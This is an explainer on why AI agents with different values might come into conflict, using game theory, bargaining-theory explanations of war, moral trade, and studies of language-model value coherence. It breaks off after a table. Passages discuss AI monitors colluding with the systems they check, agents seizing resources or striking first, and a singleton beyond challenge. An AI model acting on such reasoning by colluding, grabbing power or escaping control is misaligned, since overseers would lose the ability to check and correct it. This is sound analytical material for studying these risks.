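# Conflict among AI systems with different values, and whether one system could control them

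## What is meant by AI agents with different values, by conflict and by central control?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It might book travel, write and run code, trade shares, or negotiate a price with another agent. People and organisations now run many agents, which increasingly deal with one another. Agents differ because they act for different principals (the people or organisations they serve), such as a buyer and a seller, and because the companies that build the underlying models train them on different data and written principles. Researchers who study conflict among AI systems ask when such differences lead to damage that every side would have preferred to avoid, and what bargains or institutions could prevent it. One proposed remedy is a single system strong enough to direct all the others, though this raises other problems. Most of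 the theory comes from economics and international relations, where the parties are firms and states. The experiments are newer and mostly use large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots and agents.

### What it means for an agent to have values

In theory, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they meet two conditions. For any two outcomes, the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them (completeness), and if it prefers x to y and y to z, it must also prefer x to z (transitivity). The function gives each outcome a number, with the preferred outcome of any pair getting the higher one. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 5 and 0 represent the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too. An agent that maximises expected utility values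 a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results, so it values a coin toss between 10 and 0 as much as a certain 5. The mathematics does not restrict what the utility function tracks, which could be the agent's own survival, its owner's profits or the welfare of all animals.

Developers train a present-day language model on an enormous body of text and then adjust its behaviour, and whoever deploys it adds instructions in a prompt. Nobody writes a utility function into the model, and researchers dispute how far the resulting dispositions count as values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as AI systems gaining the right to own property. A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed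 a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found less coherence with a harder test. It took 100 of the same statements, wrote seven versions of each with increasing amounts of whatever made the outcome desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should not switch to B when A improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in only 41.3% of comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning on. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results do not fit well with the idea that coherence simply comes with scale.

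*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect their behaviour. Seven models were told that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Language-model judges that could not see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a separate comparison, the prize stayed the same and only some prompts simply urged the model to do well; the judges preferred the work from those prompts 76.8% of the time. Prizes that funded something harmful made the work worse. So the models could vary their effort, but their own rankings did not make them do so. An agent that chooses directly between two actions may follow its rankings more closely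 than these models did when writing.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that when only the framing of the prompt changed, models contradicted their own moral stance in anywhere from almost none to 78% of cases. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution. The trained weights set the centre of that distribution, and the context and the model's reasoning shift the output. It is therefore safest to define an agent's values as whatever its choices favour under the instructions it has. Two copies of one model with different prompts can then count as agents with different values.

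### Where the differences come from

Developers are one source of differences in values among AI systems. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from 2024 and 2025, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 220,000 cases, at least two models differed significantly. Anthropic's Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, the totals are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use. Models from the same developer can also disagree. Two Claude models of the same generation diverged sharply on thousands of requests,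 though a safety filter attached to one of them caused some of these differences.

Principals are another source of conflict, one that would remain even if every model were identical after training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can each be perfectly aligned, meaning that each does what its principal intends, and still clash because their principals' interests diverge.

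Training can also make agents behave differently when they have the same developer and the same task. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. When the two were paired in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is now an old and weak model. Both copies also aimed to let the emergency vehicle through, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if their values had conflicted as well as their habits.

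### Disagreement, competition and costly conflict

Two agents might draw water from the same reservoir, one to irrigate farms and the other to keep a river fit for fish. They disagree if they rank the possible divisions of the water differently. This kind of disagreement is permanent but may be harmless. They compete when each acts to get a larger share at the other's expense, for instance by bidding at an auction, which may leave both tolerably well off. Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other available outcome. If both agents pump as fast as they can and the reservoir runs dry, the crops and the fish both die, though many divisions of the water would have kept both alive.

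Hammond and colleagues define conflict in nearly the same way. When the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, they count as conflict any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning any outcome where someone could have gained without anyone else losing. This is broader than everyday usage because it includes not only wars and lawsuits but also an exhausted fishery where no one attacked anyone.

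### Two games

Game theory reduces such situations to tables of choices and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, cooperating means pumping moderately. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A one more point either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs are utilities and include everything the agent's choices favour, so neither agent has to be selfish. The one that protects the fish may care nothing for itself and still face these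 payoffs.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could rise from 3 to 4 by defecting. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma and also its only case of costly conflict.

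Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other to see who gives way.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here an agent does better by daring if the other swerves (7 rather than 6) and by swerving if the other dares (2 rather than 0). In two equilibria, one agent dares and the other swerves, and each agent prefers the one in which it dares. In a third, both agents choose at random. If B swerves with probability p, A averages 6p + 2(1 − p) by swerving and 7p by daring, which are equal at p = 2/3. When both agents swerve two times in three, neither can do better by changing, but each averages only about 4.7, and they crash in one meeting out of nine.

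A result of 7 against 2 is lopsided, and the agent with 2 may resent it, but no other outcome is better for both. The crash is worse for both than any other outcome. In Chicken, the agents always disagree over who should give way, but damaging conflict happens only if they fail to settle that disagreement. The usual explanations for why capable agents would fail to settle are private information and promises that nobody can enforce.

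Both tables describe mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place these between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the other, and games of pure conflicting interest, such as chess. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, counting only how the players rank the four outcomes, and in the great majority the players share some interest. With three players, complete opposition is close to impossible, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces against the third. Counting possible games is weak evidence of how common each kind is in practice, though Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure opposition is rare there too.

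Conflict in the sense used here, which leaves both agents worse off, can occur only if their interests partly overlap. If their interests were wholly opposed, any outcome that was worse for one would be better for the other.

### Many powers or one

In a multipolar world, several powerful agents coexist and none can dictate to the rest. The contrasting term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

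"Agency" has a broad meaning here. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart, or a moral code with no government behind it. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, the remaining agents do better by joining, and the code spreads until it is universal. If it is detailed enough to coordinate action across the world, it meets the definition. The inhabitants of a singleton can still disagree about almost everything, as citizens of a liberal state do. Bostrom (1998) said in a mailing-list message, years before the note, that the idea did not imply a unity of mind.

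According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation, with no healthier neighbour to overtake it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He offered this as an opinion, based partly on extrapolating the long trend from hunting bands to states and international bodies.

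A central controller is one system that can direct, reward or punish other agents. It would be a singleton only if nothing could challenge it, whether it reached that position through a technological lead or by general consent. A company's program that assigns work to dozens of agents and cuts off those that stray is a central controller but not a singleton, because the company can switch it off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a controller that fined each defector 2 points would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent did. A mediator has less power than a controller, since it can recommend actions but cannot force them.

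In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue describes a further possibility, an "ecosystem" of AI systems, people and firms that depend on one another. Inoue expects this dependence to make them consider one another's interests, but nobody has tested that hypothesis on such a network. The ecosystem is a kind of multipolar world as long as no member can dictate to the rest.

### How the subject developed

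In his writings on the singleton from 1998 onward, Bostrom asked whether there would be one dominant power or many. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might quickly leap far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected advances to spread among many competitors. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019–20 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton considered what would happen between several powerful systems, and drew on game theory and the study of war to look for ways to avoid conflict. Dafoe and colleagues proposed "cooperative AI" as a field in December 2020, in a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that machine-learning researchers had focused too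 much on games like chess and go, where players have nothing to cooperate about. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI's web summary of the paper, it inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation issued the report by Hammond and colleagues in 2025.

That report sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three, a scheme that *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in markets run by language models, summarises among other classifications of such risks. Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal, as with the two driving models and the ambulance. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, as in the lower right cell of either table. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, but warn that greater ability may make conflict worse. They also list seven conditions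 that can bring failures about:

- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- weaknesses of security peculiar to many-agent systems

Collusion, the remaining failure, is cooperation that harms people outside the group. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high, the shops do best together by cooperating, at 3 each, but their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017 and margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors. The same worry applies to safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, because these schemes fail if the two systems collude.

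## Do different values by themselves lead to conflict?

Different values do not lead to conflict by themselves, and agents with the same ethical outlook can still clash. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on telling one AI agent from another, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine two running copies of the same Claude model, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book a flight to Copenhagen. They find it hard to say whether the copies would cooperate. Both might be content if the user flies somewhere, or each might fight for its own itinerary. Their example has only one user, but if the copies worked for two employees whose department could afford a single trip, each would have a reason to book first, even though training had given both the same moral principles.

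Strictly speaking, copies with different prompts already have different values, but exact copies with identical prompts can also clash. Suppose each copy wants to be the one that helps the user. Philosophers call this goal indexical because "I" refers to a different agent in each case. Arbel and colleagues expect copies with this goal to compete for money and computing power, whereas copies that only want the user to get help, no matter which of them provides it, could safely share these resources. Agents must rank outcomes differently to come into conflict, but they can do so while holding the same ethics.

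### Gains from difference

Different values can also give agents a reason to cooperate. Of the two agents that share a reservoir, one irrigates farms and the other protects fish. If the farm agent stopped pumping while the fish spawn, it would lose 2 units of utility and the fish agent would gain 10. If the fish agent released its own share of the water in the driest weeks of August, it would lose 2 and the farm agent would gain 10. Neither would do this without getting something in return, but they could agree to do both, a trade that is possible only because they care about different things. Each agent would end up 8 units better off by its own measure, so nobody has to compare one agent's units with the other's.

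In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave the name "moral trade" to trades that are possible because people's moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

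Such trades can work even when two people want opposite things on one issue, provided they agree on something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the gifts would cancel out, both do better by sending the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if Rebecca thinks her side's campaigners are twice as effective as his. In her view, the two original gifts would then have the same net effect as a single $500 gift to gun rights, so she should still agree if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

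In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) extends the idea to Democrats and Republicans and to the two sides of the abortion debate, and describes it as turning zero-sum games into positive-sum ones. Strictly, Rebecca and Christopher were never in a zero-sum game, because both liked Oxfam all along. Their game only seemed zero-sum while they considered guns alone.

Moral trades between strangers are rare. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Republican donations with equal Democratic ones and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

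### Where moral trade breaks down

The reservoir deal is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that accepts the other's concession and withholds its own gets 10 instead of 8, while an agent that concedes alone loses 2. Each therefore needs evidence that the other is keeping its side of the deal. Ord calls this factual trust, and where it is absent he suggests ordinary remedies, such as receipts, repeated dealings, and deposits that a cheat would forfeit.

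He thinks what he calls counterfactual trust is a harder problem. The farm agent may have been about to stop pumping in the spawning weeks anyway. If so, the fish agent gives up its August water for nothing. A meter can show whether a pump is running, but not whether it would have run without the deal. Even Paul can't be sure that he would never have become a vegetarian anyway.

Trade may also encourage the behaviour that people pay to stop. Someone who thinks animals don't matter could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That seems too hopeful for a large market, where a buyer may gain from a deal that harms everyone else by encouraging strangers to take up the behaviour. A deal that suits both traders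 can also make the world worse according to other people's values.

Threats, like trade, exploit differences in values. Suppose the farm agent could poison a stream, losing 2 itself and making the fish agent lose 10. It could then demand anything worth up to 10 to the fish agent in return for leaving the stream alone. If the fish agent agrees, no fish die, but it is worse off than if the farm agent had never existed. If it refuses and the farm agent carries out the threat, both are worse off than if the stream had been left alone. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how good the long-term future could be, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat threats as a main reason to doubt that trade among many value systems would turn out well. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could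 cancel most of the good that trade achieves. They note that little has been published on the subject, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

### Which values make conflict more likely

Some values leave more room for a deal than others. An agent is satiable if at some point more resources stop mattering to it, and insatiable if it always wants more. Two agents that each want only 30% of a resource have no reason to fight over it. A deal is also easier when just one party is satiable. Forethought gives the example of a group that wants a pleasant, fairly conventional civilisation and another that wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other reachable galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. But satiable agents can still come into conflict if they can't all get what they need.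 An agent that needs 60% of a resource, and has no use for less, would rather fight with an even chance of winning than accept a guaranteed half.

The risk of conflict also depends on whether an agent's values concern only its own conduct or everyone's. An agent that strictly refuses to lie can work beside a liar, but an agent that wants nobody to lie has a reason to interfere. However, Ord points out that people who care mainly about their own conduct may see less to gain from moral trade. A vegetarian of this kind thinks not eating meat herself is much more important than persuading someone else to stop.

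The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that preferences about what other people do can cause trouble even when nobody interferes. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

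If each man decides for himself, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it, though both would have preferred that the prude read it instead. Respect for each man's freedom therefore leads to a conflict that makes both worse off. This result, known as the liberal paradox, would not arise if each man cared only about his own reading. The two could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd man won't, but somebody would then have to check what each of them reads in private.

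Whether agents fight also depends on their attitudes to risk. Suppose two equally strong agents want the same pie. They can split it in half or fight, which destroys a tenth of the pie and gives each an even chance of winning the rest. The table compares three agents that get different utility from a share x of the pie.

| Utility of a share x | Certain half | Fight for the remaining nine-tenths |
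|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.25 | 0.405 |

The risk-neutral agent prefers the split, because fighting gives it an average of half of 0.9, or 45% of the pie. The risk-seeking agent prefers to fight, because it values the whole pie four times as much as half of it. It would accept peace only for about 64% of the pie, since 0.64 squared is roughly 0.405, its expected utility from fighting. The two agents' minimum demands add up to more than the whole pie, so no peaceful split is acceptable to both, even though only one of them is risk-seeking. A risk-averse opponent would accept as little as 22.5%, so it and the risk-seeking agent could agree on a split.

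Even two risk-seeking agents have a better option than fighting. Tossing a coin for the undamaged pie would give each an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.405 from the fight. Ord suggests the same method for people who cannot divide what they want. But Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that the loser of such a lottery has no reason to give way unless something binds it to the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of task.) So risk-seeking leads to war only when agents cannot make the lottery binding.

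Risk-seeking is one of several traits that Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences. Another is spite, which makes an agent count its opponent's losses as gains. Two risk-neutral agents would accept any split of the pie that gave each of them at least 45%. If each subtracts half of the other's share from its own, both need at least 48.3%, so fewer splits are acceptable. If each subtracts all of the other's share, they both accept only an exactly equal split, and a fight is no worse for either of them than that split. In the extreme case, a spiteful agent acts as if its only goal were to make the other as badly off as possible.

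An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Two such agents that each insist on 60% of whatever they are dividing will fight, however small the difference between them and however much the fight destroys. Clifton thinks that agents that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely, but milder versions of these traits still shrink the range of possible deals. That makes war more likely when bargaining runs into other problems, such as uncertainty about the other side's strength.

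Such traits could arise without anyone deliberately building them in. If developers keep whichever agents score best relative to their opponents, an agent benefits from giving up 1 point whenever its opponent loses 3 as a result. Clifton compares this to the way natural selection may have favoured spite in animals. AI systems might also learn conflict-prone preferences by copying human biases that people would not endorse on reflection. Both routes are plausible, but they are still hypotheses about training.

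### Must insatiable agents fight until one is left?

One pessimistic argument is that powerful agents with insatiable goals must eventually fight until only one remains, and that any truce between them will last only until one of them can win. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in writing on AI risk, has a use for all the matter it can reach. So does an agent that wants as many pencils as possible, so whatever one gets, the other loses. Even a new version of the paperclip agent would be an enemy of the old one if its developers had changed the kind of paperclip it wanted.

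The pie example shows a gap in this argument. If the paperclip agent's utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips, it is risk-neutral, so it prefers a guaranteed half of the matter to a 50% chance of getting nine-tenths. Insatiable agents have a strong reason to avoid waste, because neither side can use metal that a war destroys. Although they are completely opposed over who gets each tonne, they share an interest in preventing that destruction.

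The argument needs a further premise, such as an advantage to attacking first. If a surprise attack raised the attacker's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds, attacking would be worth 0.6 of the pie, more than the peaceful half, and each agent would have reason to fear the other. The agents would then be fighting because they could not make peace binding, which can also happen between agents whose goals are not insatiable.

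Time pressure could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of seizing everything today, this chance grows by half each year, and the number of equally matched contenders doubles each year. Its chance of ending up as the sole winner falls to 0.75% after one year and about 0.56% after two, so it does best by attacking at once, despite the poor odds. But this assumes that the agent values nothing short of total victory. A risk-neutral agent would rather have a secure 2% of the world's resources than a 1% chance of all of them.

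The pessimistic argument is strongest when one side is far more powerful. If the stronger agent is sure to win and would lose only 1% of the resources in the process, it has no reason to leave the weaker agent more than 1%, and if it would lose nothing, it has no reason to leave the weaker agent anything.

Optimists reply that agents with opposed goals usually settle into coexistence. They cite species that benefit from one another, such as people and their gut bacteria, and species that mostly keep out of each other's way, such as people and jellyfish. In most cases, one species ignores the other. Destroying a rival tends to get harder as the survivors grow desperate, so avoiding the rival is often easier. Optimists add that greater intelligence would make avoidance and cooperation easier as well as destruction, so it gives no reason to expect more destruction.

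Examples from nature show that incompatible goals need not end in extermination, but they are a weak guide to how often they will, because species that others wiped out are no longer around to be counted. Indifference can also be fatal, as it has been for many rainforest species whose habitat people cleared without considering them. If intelligence makes both destroying and avoiding others easier, either could become the better option, and the balance between them could shift. Jellyfish and bacteria also don't plan to use all the matter on Earth, whereas an AI system might. Coexistence is a reasonable expectation for agents of similar strength that can enforce agreements, but much less so for a weak agent whose resources a strong one could easily take.

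### Would capable agents come to agree?

Much of the problem would disappear if sufficiently capable agents all arrived at the same ethics. Those who hope for this think there are moral truths that better reasoners would discover and act on. But according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee shared ethics, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent could be a brilliant scientist and strategist and still care only about paperclips. The thesis does not predict which goals training will produce.

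Forethought concludes that most people with power probably would not converge on the right ethics, even after a great deal of reflection with superintelligent AI to advise them. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they might seem very strange, and people who learned them might not care. If moral beliefs did automatically motivate people, some would avoid learning truths that demanded too much of them. An AI system could also understand ethics perfectly and not be motivated by it.

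If no such truths exist, agents have even less reason to arrive at the same values, because each reflects from its own starting point and by its own standards. Even two agents that both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best and which physical systems can have them, and nothing outside their own preferences would settle these questions.

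According to Forethought, agreement today is a poor guide to whether people's values will agree in the future. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want can both support a hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for unbroken bliss, which the second would find empty. People can also appear to agree because of outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation, but the federal government had been pressing it to do so for years.

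Wealth doesn't reliably make people more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5% return.

These are good reasons to doubt complete agreement, but peace requires much less. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, whereas two agents can avoid war as long as both prefer some available deal to fighting. Partial agreement does not always make such a deal more attractive. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship could serve both gods. Two utilitarian agents that disagreed about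 which experiences were best could be in the same position as Annie and Bob, each wanting to use the same computers to produce a kind of happiness that the other thought nearly worthless.

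## Why would rational agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Fighting usually destroys part of what the parties want, or makes them lose something else they value. Two agents that can foresee how a fight would probably go could agree on a similar division in advance and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war overlook this. Two such explanations are that each side expected to gain more than it lost, and that no higher authority stood over them. Both can be true while a deal that each side prefers to war is still available, so an explanation also has to show what kept them from making it. A 2023 handbook chapter by the economists Baliga and Sjostrom still starts from the same puzzle.

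### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a pie worth 1, which could be computing time, a market or a piece of land. If they fight, A wins the whole pie with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, whoever wins. If both are risk-neutral, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A prefers a share x to fighting if x is more than p − a. B would get the remaining 1 − x, and prefers that to fighting if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. So both prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to fighting. This is the bargaining range, and it is a + b wide, which is the total value the fight would destroy.

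In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and either can instead fight, paying $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. If one player had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $70 on average to that player, and the other would lose $10 on average. The stronger player would get a bigger share in a deal, but neither player would have a reason to fight.

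Ethical commitments enter the model through a and b, which measure how much each agent would lose by fighting, relative to how much it values what is at stake. An agent that cares intensely about the outcome has a low value on this measure, even if the fight would wreck most of its equipment. Strong convictions therefore narrow the range of deals that both agents prefer to fighting, but don't eliminate it. This result requires that what is at stake be divisible, that neither agent be risk-seeking, and that there be a true probability of victory, though the agents may not know it.

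### Private information

Now let p be 0.5 and A's cost be 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A low-cost B will accept a demand for up to 0.55 of the pie, and a high-cost B will accept one for up to 0.85.

A can safely demand 0.55, which B accepts whether its costs of fighting are high or low. Or A can demand 0.85. A high-cost B accepts this, but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If B has high costs with probability q, the higher demand gives A an average of 0.85q + 0.4(1 − q), which is more than 0.55 whenever q is above one third. At q = 0.6 the average is 0.67, so A takes the gamble, and war follows in the 40% of cases where B's costs are low. In those cases, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.55 would have been better for both than war, even though A made the best choice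 it could with what it knew.

A learns nothing if B just says that its costs are low, because a high-cost B would say the same if A believed it. The high-cost B would then keep 0.45 of the pie instead of 0.15. Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk, and Fearon proved that they do not change the risk of war in this sort of game, provided A does not pick its demands at random. A signal can carry information if a weaker or less determined party would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it tends to work because it creates a real danger of war.

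Disagreements about strength have the same source. If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would hold out for $80 and no split would satisfy them. But two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it struck immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast about this, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

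Private information does not explain every war well. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when a rival refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that the difficulty of judging a complicated contest might matter more than military secrets. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), pointed to long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually had a good idea of one another's strength and determination.

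### Shifting power

Agents can also fight when neither has private information. Suppose two agents, A and B, have a pie of size 1 to divide today and another tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.3. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war today takes both pies.

Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. If A instead got seven-tenths of each pie, A would have 1.4 and B 0.6, so both would be better off. But nothing forces B to keep this deal tomorrow. By then, fighting will be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, and if B sets the terms, it will offer A no more than that. Even if B gives A all of today's pie, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, which is less than the 1.3 A expects from fighting today, so A attacks.

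According to Fearon, a declining power, A, attacks its rising rival, B, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. A does not suspect B of hidden malice either. B's future strength harms B here, and B would gladly bind itself not to exploit that strength if it could. Fearon notes that a rising power may even want to give some of its new strength away. In the European diplomacy of earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

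The outcome of this example depends on who makes the demand tomorrow. Fighting will then be worth 0.6 to B, so A could get as much as 0.4 if it made the demand. Peace would be worth up to 1.4 to A, and A would not need to attack. With a bigger shift in power, A would do better to attack today even if it could make the demand tomorrow. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, war today would be worth 1.5 to A, and peace at most 1.3.

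Powell showed more generally that war is unavoidable, however the parties bargain, if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than a war would waste. In the example with the bigger shift, B can secure 0.3 by fighting today and 0.7 by fighting tomorrow. That is an increase of 0.4, while a war would waste only 0.2.

Powell showed that surprise attacks fit the same pattern, because whoever waits to be attacked suddenly loses power. Fearon compared the parties to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 2/3 if it strikes first and 1/3 if B does. No division can keep both agents from attacking if the gap between these probabilities is larger than their combined cost of fighting, a + b. With costs of 0.1 each, a + b is only 0.2,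 which is less than the gap of 1/3, so no deal holds. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, since the loser may not survive to the next round. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more likely that they make other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of possible deals.

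Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. AI agents could face the same problem with computing power, since an agent that gives some up today may be weaker in every later negotiation.

Powell also models how the cost of staying armed can lead to war without a shift in power. If deterring a rival costs more over the years than a war to eliminate it, a party may choose the war, even though both would save money by agreeing to disarm.

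### Indivisible goods and incompatible commitments

Some goods seem impossible to share, such as sole control of a computer network. If two agents each value control at 1, have an even chance of winning a fight, and would lose 0.1 by fighting, then fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Going without the network is worth 0, so whichever agent gets it in a deal, the other would rather fight.

Fearon accepted that indivisibility could logically cause war but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. As with the lottery between risk-seeking agents, a coin toss, worth 0.5 to each, would be better than fighting if the loser were bound to accept the result. He compared this to arbitration in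 a contract dispute, which is of little use if the losing party can ignore the ruling.

The ability to make binding promises can lead to conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and before any talks, each can either stay flexible or commit to fighting unless it gets 55%. Two flexible agents split the pie evenly, and a flexible agent gives way to a committed one. If both commit, they fight, because they can't both get 55%.

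| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **A binds itself** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.4, 0.4 |

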